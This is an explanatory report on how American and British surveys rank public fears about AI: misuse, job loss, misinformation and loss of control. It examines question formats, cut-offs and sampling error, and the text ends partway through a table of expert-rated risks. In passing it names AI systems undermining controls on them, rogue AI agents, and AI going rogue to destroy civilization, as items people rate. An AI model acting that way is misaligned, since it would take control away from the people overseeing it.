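# How the public ranks AI misuse against job loss, loss of control and other AI fears

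## The fears being compared and the questions used to compare them

Public opinion surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) often ask which of its possible harms worry people most. Respondents see a list that may include job loss, misinformation, fraud, surveillance, terrorism and AI systems escaping human control, and pollsters publish the answers as a ranking. The top-ranked harm varies between surveys. Job loss came first, at 64%, in a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude chatbot. Misinformation came first, at 86%, in a smaller American survey reported in Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026). In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, the harm most often called a high risk was AI hacking secure computer systems, at 73%, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more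 data centers*.

These pollsters asked about different harms, worded them differently, and measured different reactions. Their results are easier to compare if you know what kinds of harm they listed and what a percentage means under each kind of question.

### The kinds of harm

Misuse is harm people cause by deliberately using AI to deceive, defraud, spy, attack or kill. "Criminal use", one of the 20 harms on Anthropic's list, is a clear example.

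Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. The word is jargon, and the closest item in a public survey is usually one about "rogue AI". Anthropic, for instance, treats the fear of AI "going rogue" as a fear of misalignment.

Instead of misalignment, most pollsters offer the broader option of loss of control, meaning AI acting on its own in ways people cannot stop. In *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), CBS News asked about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Misalignment is a fault in a system and does not always involve loss of control, since an operator may still be able to switch off a misaligned chatbot. Specialists also define loss of control more broadly than pollsters do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the term to any scenario in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside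 human control with no clear path to regaining it. This includes AI systems undermining the controls on them, people passively handing over control, and people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system. A respondent who chooses "rogue AI" is probably thinking only of the first of these.

Structural harm comes from the wide adoption of AI and can occur without anyone intending it. Job loss is the standard survey item, and in the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll 65% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would eliminate many jobs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) named the category in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, where they objected to the habit of dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that both labels direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. Their historical example was the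 European railway network before the First World War. On one reading of that war's origins, interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization, although the trains ran as designed and nobody was abusing them. They put job loss in the same category because employers can replace workers with cheaper machines without any malice or malfunction.

Expert assessments now use much the same division. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control falls under malfunctions, along with ordinary unreliability, and labour-market effects fall under systemic risks.

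### Items that resist sorting

"Misinformation" is the most troublesome item because it is ambiguous, appears on many lists and tends to score high. Respondents may think of a foreign government flooding social media with fabricated video, which is misuse, or of a chatbot inventing a court case, which is an unintended error. Specialists use separate words for these. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reserves "misinformation" for falsehoods that people or systems spread without intent to deceive, and "disinformation" for the deliberate kind. Who is to blame depends largely on this distinction. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from earlier classifications, lists an AI system as the cause of 87% of the risks under "false or misleading information", and humans as the cause of 72% of those under disinformation, surveillance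 and influence at scale.

Surveys don't give respondents such a glossary. Verasight's wording, "misinformation in AI output", suggests chatbot errors, while Anthropic's comparison of its misinformation item to the spread of misinformation on social media suggests misuse. Either reading would come naturally to many people. In a survey by University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 53.3% of respondents said they had personally come across "hallucinations", the term for things a chatbot makes up. A high score for misinformation is therefore evidence of a fear of misuse only where the question's wording excludes chatbot errors, and it often doesn't.

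The hacking item has a similar problem. "AI hacking secure computer systems" fits a criminal using AI as a tool and an AI system acting alone equally well. The AI is grammatically the hacker, but people also say that a drone bombed a bridge without meaning that the drone decided to. Respondents in October 2026 had reason to think of either reading. Bengio and colleagues report that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI to assist cyber operations. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, introduced its results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents (agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

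*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) splits this fear into two categories. It reports a Delphi study of 24 risks, in which 272 AI experts answered in several rounds and saw one another's reasoning in between. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covered people deliberately using AI as a tool, and "dangerous capabilities" covered abilities, such as cyber-offence, that could do mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap in practice. The answers of the 73% in the October poll could fit either category, and the item's wording doesn't show how those respondents would have split.

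Some items name an outcome but not its cause. A third of Americans in the same poll saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, but a respondent might have had in mind an engineered virus or a machine nobody can switch off. Other items combine different causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count the erosion of privacy as a structural effect of cheap data collection, while allowing that it can also be malicious, so a "loss of privacy" item covers both stalking and data collection by advertisers.

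### Four ways of asking

In a rating battery, respondents score each harm separately on the same scale, and the percentage for each harm is the share of people who reach some cut-off. Respondents don't have to rank one harm above another, so the percentages can add up to far more than 100, and a respondent who worries about everything raises all of them.

The share of people counted as worried depends heavily on the pollster's cut-off. Verasight's 86% for misinformation includes everyone who was at least "somewhat concerned". The figure falls to 58% if only the "very" and "extremely" concerned are counted, and to 33% for the "extremely" concerned alone. Anthropic likewise counted anyone in the top four positions of a five-point scale as worried. Polls also use different scales. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to judge how high the risk was, and someone can judge mass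 job losses very likely while feeling quite safe in their own job.

A pick-list question asks for the one, two or three biggest worries from a fixed list. The percentage is the share of people who picked each harm, and because picks are limited, one harm can gain only if another loses. A low figure means that few people put the harm ahead of the rest, though many may still worry about it. The figures add up to 100 if everyone picks one item and to 300 if everyone picks three. Anthropic used this format for hopes, asking respondents to choose three from a list of 17, and "curing diseases" led with 48%. Each hope would have drawn about 18% if people had chosen at random, so what counts as a high score depends on the length of the list. Anthropic warns that these figures are not comparable with those from its battery of fears, even though the same people answered both.

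A two-way comparison asks which of two harms worries the respondent more. Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans worried 52% more and agents 33%, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity. The 33% excludes people who worry about agents but worry more about human misuse. Someone terrified of both, but slightly more of misuse, is counted in the 52% along with someone mildly uneasy about misuse and indifferent to agents. CBS News asked about a similar pair of harms in separate questions and found that most Americans worried about each, with more worried about people using AI to harm others.

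With an open-ended question, people answer in their own words and researchers sort the answers into categories afterwards. Each percentage is the share of people who mentioned a harm without prompting and whose answer was put in that category. Figures tend to be low because most people mention only one or two harms. If 5% bring up rogue AI, the other 95% may still say they are worried about it when asked. People don't have to choose from a pollster's list, but researchers still have to decide which category fits a one-word answer like "hacking".

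### When a gap in the ranking is real

Pollsters interview a sample, and chance will make the sample differ from the public. The margin of error gives the likely size of that difference. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and a share near 50%, this comes to about 3 percentage points, so about 95 in 100 such samples would land within 3 points of the true figure. Smaller groups have wider margins. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, the margin was 2 points for the full sample and 2.8 for questions only half the sample answered.

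The published margin of error applies to a single percentage, but a ranking depends on the gap between two. In Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, an April 2026 poll with a margin of 3 points, 51% of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans. The margin on that 5-point lead is about 6 points, twice the published one, because a sample with too many supporters of one party will usually have too few of the other. Fox News therefore rightly reported no clear advantage. Quinnipiac University Poll's 19-point gap is large enough to be a clear difference.

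When a survey asks people to rate each fear separately, it is harder to judge whether a gap between two fears exceeds sampling error, because the same person can worry about both. The margin of error on the gap depends on how many people worry about one but not the other, which can't be worked out from the headline percentages. Verasight found that 86% of respondents worried about misinformation, 82% about job loss and 81% about bias, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The one-point gap between job loss and bias is too small to rank them. The four-point gap between misinformation and job loss is a closer call, because its margin of error would be nearly 4 points if as few people as possible worried about both.

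Anthropic's national margin of error is 0.6 points, so the 8-point gap between job loss (64%) and the fear of becoming unable to think without AI (56%) is not chance. In Wyoming, where the margin is 9.1 points, a gap that size could easily be chance. But a large sample does not fix a vague question or an unusual list of fears. Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos (2026) note in their April poll results that sampling error is not the only cause of differences between polls, and Fox News adds that question wording and order can influence results.

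### The same people, two rankings

A question's format can reverse a ranking even when there is no sampling error and every item is clear. Suppose that, of 100 people, 45 fear job loss most, 30 fear loss of control most, and 25 fear misinformation most. All 100 are at least somewhat worried about misinformation, but people worry about job loss or loss of control only if it is their greatest fear. Misinformation would rank last if a poll asked for people's greatest fear, but first if it asked whether they were worried about each harm.

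| Question put to the same 100 people | Misinformation | Job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating battery: at least somewhat worried | 100 | 45 | 30 |
| Pick-list: choose one | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| Pick-list: choose up to two | 100 | 45 | 30 |

Misinformation ranks first in the top row and last in the second, although people's views are the same in both. The battery measures how many people have a worry, while "choose one" measures how many rank it first. Allowing a second choice puts misinformation back on top, because everyone who fears something else most has misinformation as their other worry.

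Misinformation would also win both two-way comparisons, even though it finishes last in the "choose one" question. It would beat loss of control by 70 to 30, because the 45 people who fear job loss most worry about misinformation but not about loss of control. It would beat job loss by 55 to 45.

Real public opinion is messier than this, but there is a hint of the same effect in the expert panel's answers. Saeri and colleagues had experts estimate the severity of the risks and, separately, choose the three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th by severity and 8th by choice. The comparison is imperfect because the experts judged severity only for risks within their own expertise but chose their three from the full list, and because severity is not quite the same as concern. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top on both measures, which is stronger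 support for their high position than either measure alone.

### The two claims

People who report on these surveys often conclude that the public fears what other people will do with AI more than AI itself. Anthropic wrote that Americans tended to be more concerned with misuse than with misalignment, because they cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, drew a similar conclusion from the university's two-way comparison. If this conclusion reflects public opinion and not just how the question was asked, it should hold in more than one question format, and when each item clearly concerns either people's use of AI or AI itself.

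This report tests whether the public ranks misuse above loss of control and whether it ranks misuse above job loss. The second claim has less initial support, because job loss ranked above every form of misuse listed in Anthropic's own set of survey questions.

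## Surveys that rate each AI harm separately

Anthropic's survey is the strongest evidence for the view that Americans fear job loss more than anything else AI might do. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over online between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, flagged the ones that personally concerned them, and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%.

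Criminal use and surveillance followed. Anthropic reports that only three harms worried a majority, so every clear form of misuse on the list, including terrorism, must have worried less than 50% of respondents. Job loss was therefore at least 14 points ahead of each of them.

Rogue AI came last, with 27% worried about it destroying civilization, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, a news article that reproduces Anthropic's chart. Misuse therefore ranked above rogue AI, as Anthropic wrote, but any clear form of misuse led it by at most 23 points, compared with 37 points for job loss.

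The comparison is also somewhat uneven. If The Decoder's description follows the wording of the question, respondents had to imagine an AI that goes rogue and then destroys civilization. Someone who expects a rogue AI to empty bank accounts or shut down a hospital, but not to destroy civilization, might reasonably not flag that harm. "Criminal use" covers crimes of any severity, so someone worried only about minor scams, such as fake parking fines, can flag it.

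### Surveys in which misuse came first

Three months before Anthropic's survey, job loss came second in a poll for the news agency Reuters. Ipsos (2025) interviewed 4,446 American adults on August 13–18, 2025, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Davis (2025), in *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*, lists the shares who were concerned about each harm:

- political chaos caused by rivals of the United States, 77%
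- AI putting too many people out of work permanently, 71%
- uncontrollable consequences, 67%
- AI replacing in-person relationships, 66%
- the amount of electricity AI needs, 61%

Political chaos is a fairly clear case of misuse because the item specifies who would cause it. BusinessWorld, which carried the Reuters story, linked the result to the now common use of AI to make realistic videos of events that never happened. The item drew more concern than job loss even though it excludes domestic troublemakers and all crime unconnected with politics. But the job item was also narrow, because it covered only permanent unemployment. Respondents who expected heavy but temporary layoffs could truthfully answer that it didn't concern them.

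Near the top of this list, political chaos led job loss by 6 points, and job loss led uncontrollable consequences by 4. Both gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error, because the margin on each would be at most slightly over 2 points. The one-point difference between uncontrollable consequences and relationships is too small to rank them.

In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking ran a smaller study with a longer list of concerns. It recruited 403 Americans through Positly, its online recruitment platform, and showed them 16 concerns one at a time in random order. Participants rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Travis M.'s *Study Report* ranked the concerns by average rating, so strong concern counted for more than mild concern and no cut-off was needed.

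| Place | Concern |
|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals |
| 3 | Authoritarian control |
| 4 | Elimination of jobs |
| 5 | Concentration of power |
| 6 | "Slaughterbots" (autonomous weapons) |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI systems |
| 8 | Ideological bias |
| 9 | Plagiarism of human work |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination |
| 11 | Inequality |
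| 12 | People using AI secretly |
| 13 | Superintelligence |
| 14 | Low-quality AI content |
| 15 | Relationships with AI |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems themselves |

The top three harms all mainly involve misuse. Misinformation is more clearly a form of misuse here than usual, because the definition participants read mentioned deepfakes and swarms of bots pretending to be human, which people make on purpose.

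The survey had only 403 participants, so the order of many neighbouring concerns in this table is uncertain. Travis M. reports that the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom 12, but that the uncertainty range for job loss overlapped with those of the concerns above it. Job loss therefore ranked in the leading group or just behind it. The sample is also a less reliable guide to national opinion than the Ipsos panel, which Ipsos recruits by probability sampling. Three-quarters of Clearer Thinking's participants rated their own knowledge of AI as at least moderate.

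### One cut-off, two very different scores

The survey company Verasight polled 1,519 American adults about AI on September 3–8, 2025, in a survey it sponsored itself. It found that 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 82% about job loss, and 67% about people developing relationships with AI. Verasight reported no result for loss of control.

Anthropic and Verasight both counted answers of "somewhat" or stronger as concern, but Anthropic's figures were 34 points lower for misinformation and 18 points lower for job loss. The surveys were only about two months apart, so it's unlikely that public worry about misinformation fell that much between them.

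A likelier explanation is that Anthropic's questionnaire had an extra step. Verasight asked directly how concerned people were about each issue, while Anthropic's respondents first had to pick the harms that concerned them personally from a list of 20. People going down a long list may skip harms that they would call somewhat concerning if asked about each one. This would lower the figures more for harms that many people worry about mildly, which could help explain why misinformation was 12 points behind job loss in Anthropic's survey but 4 points ahead in Verasight's. The wording may also have contributed, since Verasight asked about misinformation "in AI output", which almost every chatbot user has encountered.

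The two surveys that asked directly agree more closely with each other. On relationships with AI, Verasight's figure is 67% and the Reuters/Ipsos poll's is 66%. On job loss, the Reuters/Ipsos figure is 11 points lower. Its question specified "too many people" and "permanently", while Verasight asked only about AI taking jobs from humans.

### Milder and more extreme versions of losing control

On October 9–13, 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults how high a risk they saw of various consequences as AI grows, rather than how worried they were. The Pulse of NH reported that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs being eliminated, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% of greater economic inequality, and 33% of human extinction.

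None of these five items is clearly about misuse, since "AI hacking" is ambiguous, so the poll is little help in comparing misuse with loss of control. But extinction came last of the five, and related fears also ranked low in other surveys. Rogue AI came last of 20 in Anthropic's survey, and superintelligence came 13th of 16 in Clearer Thinking's.

Each of those items describes an extreme event. Clearer Thinking defined superintelligence as a "hypothetical scenario", which may have made people less worried about it. Travis M. suggests a similar reason for the low concern about AI suffering, the only item with an average rating below "somewhat concerned". People may have thought it improbable, and no famous figures were telling them to take it seriously.

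Less extreme forms of losing control got higher ratings. Ceding control to AI systems came seventh in the Clearer Thinking study, six places above superintelligence. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 67% were concerned about consequences that people could not control, close to the 71% who were concerned about job loss. In the October 2026 poll, nearly as many people saw a high risk of losing the ability to make decisions without AI as saw a high risk to jobs.

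However, these items do not closely match the fear of an AI system that escapes its operators. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) gives the wording of the Reuters item as "unpredictable consequences", which could include an economic slump or the decline of reading. Clearer Thinking illustrated ceding control with advertising software and video recommendations, where people hand over decisions without any AI system resisting them. Losing the ability to decide without AI is even closer to dependency, the second most common fear in Anthropic's survey.

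CBS News asked about loss of control more directly in September 2026, when it surveyed 2,051 adults about AI models acting on their own to harm people, without mentioning extinction or the end of civilization. Most were worried, though more worried about people using AI to harm others. Extinction's low ranking therefore doesn't mean that few people worry about control. About eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, roughly as many as wanted it to protect workers, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

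### How much of each score is general worry

People who worry about one AI harm tend to worry about the others. Travis M. found that the correlations between the 16 concerns were all positive, with a mean of 0.48. A correlation of 0 means that two ratings show no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 means that they do so perfectly. Travis M. also used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying traits behind many answers, and found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's ratings.

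These results are closely related. If 16 ratings all had the same correlation *r* with one another, one common dimension would account for (1 + 15*r*)/16 of their total variance. With *r* = 0.48, this comes to 8.2/16, or 51%, almost exactly the share the factor analysis gave.

Travis M. interprets the common factor as a person's overall level of concern about AI, which probably accounts for most of it. But some people choose high numbers on any scale, so answers to 16 questions in the same format would correlate somewhat for that reason alone. In either case, a good deal of a person's rating of deepfakes or superintelligence is unrelated to that specific topic.

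General worry cannot create a ranking by itself, because someone who rates every harm one point higher still ranks them in the same order. But it does change the percentages, and can make a difference between groups look more specific to one harm than it is. Anthropic reports that 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, against 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. It suggests that experience with AI may build useful skills or reveal the technology's limits. But worry about dependency was also 16 points lower among daily users at work, at 46% against 62% for those who never used it there. People who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried about every harm, which Anthropic thinks probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. The lower fear of job loss may have the same cause.

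The correlation also makes comparisons between concerns more precise. When the same people rate two concerns, those who give high ratings raise both averages, so much of the sampling error cancels out in the gap between them. If the ratings have equal spread, the margin of error on the gap is √(1 − *r*) times what it would be for two unrelated sets of answers. At a correlation of 0.48, it is about 28% narrower. Overlapping ranges of uncertainty therefore make the Clearer Thinking ranking look a little less reliable than it is. Job loss may belong below the top three, though the published figures don't establish it.

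Travis M. ran a randomised experiment to test whether more information about the harms would raise concern. All 403 participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and 203 of them also read a longer description with examples. The example for authoritarian control was Chinese police using facial recognition to find and arrest a man at a stadium, and the one for scams was criminals cloning a child's voice to ask a parent for money. Average concern was 0.14 points higher on the 0-to-4 scale in the group that read the longer descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

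Travis M. concludes that giving people more detail in a survey is unlikely to distort the results much. The experiment supports this for large distortions but was too small to rule out modest ones, because a 95% interval around a non-significant difference of 0.14 must reach at least 0.28. For comparison, women's average concern was 0.25 points higher than men's after adjusting for other traits, which the study treats as a real but modest difference. The experiment compared the groups' overall concern, which could stay the same if a description raised one concern and lowered another. Both groups read the same short definitions, so the experiment didn't test the effect of rewording them.

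### Worry, risk and expected effects

"High risk" is harder to interpret than "worried" because risk depends on both how likely an event is and how bad it would be. If two people both think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, one may call this a high risk because everyone would die, and the other a low risk because it probably won't happen. The 65% for jobs and the 33% for extinction therefore don't show that people are twice as worried about jobs.

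It is also unclear how high a risk respondents saw. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech news report on the same poll, describes the job figure as the share who saw a "high or very high" risk. If that translation follows the questionnaire, ABC's "high risk" combines two separate answers, "high" and "very high".

Other pollsters ask what effect AI will have. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 American adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026. Over the next ten years, 69% expected AI to have a negative impact on personal privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on employment and 51% on the accuracy of news and information online. Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 registered voters in April, and the two areas that both surveys covered ranked in the same order, with 63% saying AI hurt privacy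 and 56% saying it hurt job creation.

These results show only that job loss doesn't come first on every list. They don't show that misuse ranks above it, because harms to privacy and to children don't always come from misuse. A company that collects personal data to sell shoes damages privacy without committing a crime, and a badly designed chatbot can harm children as well as a predator can.

People are also more likely to expect AI to harm employment in general than to worry about their own jobs. In February and March 2026, 29% of people surveyed by the Annenberg center were at least somewhat worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Since 30% of the sample were not working, this is about four in ten of those who were. When the center surveyed mostly the same people in the summer, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment.

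Clearer Thinking found a similar gap when it asked about AI as a whole. While 55% of respondents were highly concerned about its effects on society, 35% were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves than for society. This gap makes the word "personally" in Anthropic's question hard to interpret. Some respondents may have flagged only harms they expected to suffer themselves, and others any that worried them about the country's future. A retired person worried about young people's prospects might or might not have flagged job loss.

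### Party and education

Democrats and Republicans rank the harms in a similar order but differ more in the gaps between them. The clearest example is inequality in the October 2026 poll, where 66% of Democrats, 57% of independents and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk. Losing the ability to decide without AI worried 68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans to the same degree, so inequality was 2 points behind it among Democrats and 19 points behind among Republicans. Fewer people in each party saw a high risk of extinction (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans). Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of hacking and of job losses.

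In Anthropic's survey, too, job loss was the top fear in both parties, at 67% among Democrats and 62% among Republicans. It also came first in every state, ranging from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa. In the Annenberg survey, the ranking may differ by party. Democrats were equally likely to expect harm to jobs and to children's safety (66% each), while Republicans were more likely to expect harm to children's safety (57%) than to jobs (50%). The sample included only 515 Republicans, so their seven-point gap could be due to chance.

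Clearer Thinking found that more conservative participants were less concerned about inequality (correlation −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16). The other 14 concerns had no meaningful link with conservatism. The inequality result fits the party gap in the October 2026 poll. The poll's extinction result fits less well, since Clearer Thinking had found no meaningful link between conservatism and concern about superintelligence a year earlier. The subject may have become more partisan since then, or Democrats and Republicans may differ more on extinction than on superintelligence.

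Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than those with a high school education or less. Anthropic notes that AI is taking on the kind of work people with postgraduate degrees do. The gap probably doesn't come from greater worry about AI in general, because Clearer Thinking found no link between education and overall concern. If that holds for the whole country, job loss should be further ahead of the other fears among the most educated.

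### Agreement about loss of control, disagreement about jobs

| Survey | Job loss | Leading misuse item | Items nearest to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Reuters, August 2025 | 71%, second | Political chaos caused by rivals, 77% | Uncontrollable consequences, 67% |
| Verasight, September 2025 | 82%, second | None clearly misuse | None reported |
| Travis M., October 2025 | Fourth of 16 | Misinformation and deepfakes, first | Ceding control, seventh; superintelligence, 13th |
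| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | 64%, first of 20 | Criminal use, under 50% | Rogue AI, 27%, last |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 65%, second of five | None clearly misuse | Extinction, 33%, last |

Three of these surveys included both a clear form of misuse and some version of losing control, and in all three the leading misuse item ranked higher. The surveys differ in sample, scale and wording, which gives their agreement some weight. However, the pattern applies to serious misuse. Secretly passing off AI work as one's own is also deliberate deception, but it came 12th in the Clearer Thinking study, below ceding control. The size of the lead also depends on the version of losing control. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the broad item about uncontrollable consequences was 10 points behind political chaos but still concerned two-thirds of the public.

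The ranking of job loss is less settled. It was well ahead of every clear form of misuse in Anthropic's survey, but behind misuse in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and the Clearer Thinking study. All three took place within four months, so a change in public opinion probably doesn't explain the difference. Chance doesn't explain it either, because Anthropic's survey and the Reuters/Ipsos poll both had samples large enough for their leads to be real. The questions also differed. Anthropic had respondents pick harms from a long list before rating them, while Ipsos asked about a vivid form of misuse involving a foreign enemy.

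In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% of respondents were concerned about political chaos and 71% about job loss. At least 48% must therefore have been concerned about both, and they did not have to choose between the two.

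## Surveys that ask for the one or three biggest worries

Pick-list questions make people choose between their fears, provided the pollster really does limit the picks.

### American lists led by scams

Manipulation and misinformation finished just ahead of job loss in an American survey by Statista Consumer Insights, a survey service of the data company Statista. Gaudiaut (2025), in *America's Biggest AI Concerns*, gives the share of adults who named each concern:

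- manipulation of people, 46%
- misinformation, 45%
- millions of jobs being replaced, 41%
- environmental impact through power consumption, 27%
- a threat to their own job, 23%

Gaudiaut doesn't say how many concerns respondents could pick, but it must have been more than one, because the first four percentages add up to 159. If the figure for people's own jobs comes from the same list, the total is 182. A limit of two picks would cap the total at 200, leaving at most 18 points for all the other concerns combined. Respondents could therefore probably choose three or more, and perhaps as many as they liked. With no limit, the question would work more like a rating battery with yes-or-no answers, because choosing job loss wouldn't stop respondents from choosing other concerns.

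The infographic's title begins "Scams, Fake-News, Jobs", which suggests that Statista means deliberate falsehoods and manipulation by fraudsters. If so, two forms of misuse rank slightly above job loss. Manipulation leads jobs by five points, but in a sample of 1,000 people the margin of error on that lead could be nearly 6 points, depending on how many people named both. Far fewer people saw a threat to their own job than to jobs in general, as in the Annenberg center's surveys.

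Fraud had a clearer lead in a poll that did limit the picks. The polling company JL Partners asked more than 3,000 Americans for their top three AI concerns between December 2025 and February 2026. *America's AI Fears Exposed*, an unsigned article that describes respondents as telling the Daily Mail newspaper their views, gives these shares:

| Concern | Share placing it in their top three |
|---|---|
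| Falling for AI-powered fraud | 37% |
| Inaccurate information from chatbots | 32% |
| Surveillance and monitoring using AI | 28% |
| Intelligent robots lowering human creativity | 24% |
| Chatbots' effect on education | 19% |
| Lack of transparency from AI companies | 19% |
| AI showing political bias | 18% |

These seven shares add up to 177, but the full list would add up to 300 if everyone used all three picks. Some of the missing 123 points went to children's safety, which 14% of respondents ranked as their number one concern. Its top-three share must be at least 14% and at most 37%, the share for fraud, which came first. Even if it were 37%, the remaining 86 points would require at least three more options, since none of those can be above 37% either.

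The list therefore probably had at least 11 options, and the article gives no figure for job loss or loss of control. If either was on the list, it finished behind fraud, but if neither was, the poll can't show whether people fear misuse more than those two risks. The poll does show that people put surveillance ahead of corporate secrecy, since the nine-point gap is too large to be chance in a sample of this size.

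The results on children show how a priority differs from a rating. Adults aged 18 to 49 were especially likely to be concerned about children's safety. But when the poll asked about AI's overall impact on children, those aged 30 to 49 were the least likely to call it bad. 14% of them thought it very negative, compared with about a third of people over 65. Many people in their thirties and forties have children at home, which could make the subject a priority even for those who are fairly optimistic about AI's effect on children. Older people may think AI is worse for children and still use their picks on fraud, since scammers often target them by cloning a grandchild's voice.

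### British surveys of data and AI

Crime also came first when the British government asked people to pick three risks, although the question was about data in general. Its tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, had 4,947 online respondents in July and August 2024. They saw a list of possible risks from the use of data in society, and the leading choices were:

- data being hacked, stolen or held insecurely, 57%
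- organisations selling data for profit, 54%
- surveillance, 33%
- too little choice about when data is shared, 32%

The list also included important decisions being made without human input, some people being left behind, and the environmental effects of storing and processing data. People aged 55 and over tended to be the most concerned about every risk except the environmental one, which worried those aged 18 to 34 more.

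Hacking and theft are plainly misuse, but selling data usually isn't misuse in the sense of deception or attack, because a company can do it legally and openly. This fear of an ordinary business practice was the second most common choice, 21 points ahead of surveillance.

The survey also covered "digitally disengaged" people, who make little use of the internet, and their answers look very different. They called nearly everything a risk: 93% chose the sale of data, 92% hacking or theft, 91% decisions without human input, 89% too little choice and 88% people being left behind. These figures add up to 453%, but three picks per person could total at most 300%, so this group must have answered without that limit.

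Some of the difference may be real, because people who avoid the internet may trust it less, but the format explains much of it. The sale of data ranked 22 points above lack of choice among online respondents and 4 points above it among the disengaged. Decisions made without human input did not reach the top four online, yet nine in ten disengaged people saw them as a risk. This contrast is especially relevant to loss of control, because such decisions are a mild version of it.

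The online respondents also had to choose the better of two imaginary data-sharing arrangements, with no option to refuse to share data. The organisations sharing and receiving the data accounted for over 70% of people's preferences, safeguards for 15% and the purpose for only 12%. Big technology companies put people off most. Private healthcare providers put them off moderately when receiving data, and the police slightly. *Public attitudes to data and AI* links the reaction to healthcare providers with worry about profit, and the reaction to the police with worry about surveillance. If these links are right, the results support the order in the pick-list, but respondents weren't asked for their reasons.

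A more recent British survey, by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), did ask about AI. Of the 30,698 people aged 16 and over surveyed between November 2025 and March 2026, 74% were concerned that information produced by AI might be inaccurate. During the same winter, only 32% of Americans in the JL Partners poll put inaccurate chatbots in their top three worries. This difference doesn't show that Britons worry about inaccuracy more than twice as much. Some of DSIT's questions let respondents choose any number of answers, and if this was one of them, they could choose inaccuracy without leaving out another concern, such as fraud.

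Other British research measures concern about specific uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies public attitudes to AI with the Alan Turing Institute, found that 59% of respondents were concerned about AI being used to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, up from 44% in 2022/23. This fear doesn't fit neatly under misuse, job loss or rogue AI, because a government that uses software to process benefit claims isn't attacking anyone and the software may work as intended.

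These surveys can't establish whether Britons and Americans rank AI harms differently, because no two used the same question. They show only that a crime with individual victims led both three-pick lists, fraud in the United States and data theft in the United Kingdom. Studies that put the same questions to people in several countries are uncommon. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that 10.4% covered more than one country, while 28.3% presented research on the United States. It also found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was almost absent from the empirical studies. This may help explain why fears of losing control to such systems feature so little in these pick-lists.

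### What the expert panel chose

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is a better test of whether misuse beats misalignment in a pick-list, because it included both and limited the picks to three. Its drawback is that the respondents were AI experts, so it can't show what the public thinks. They chose from these 24 risks:

| Group | Risks on the list |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
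| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
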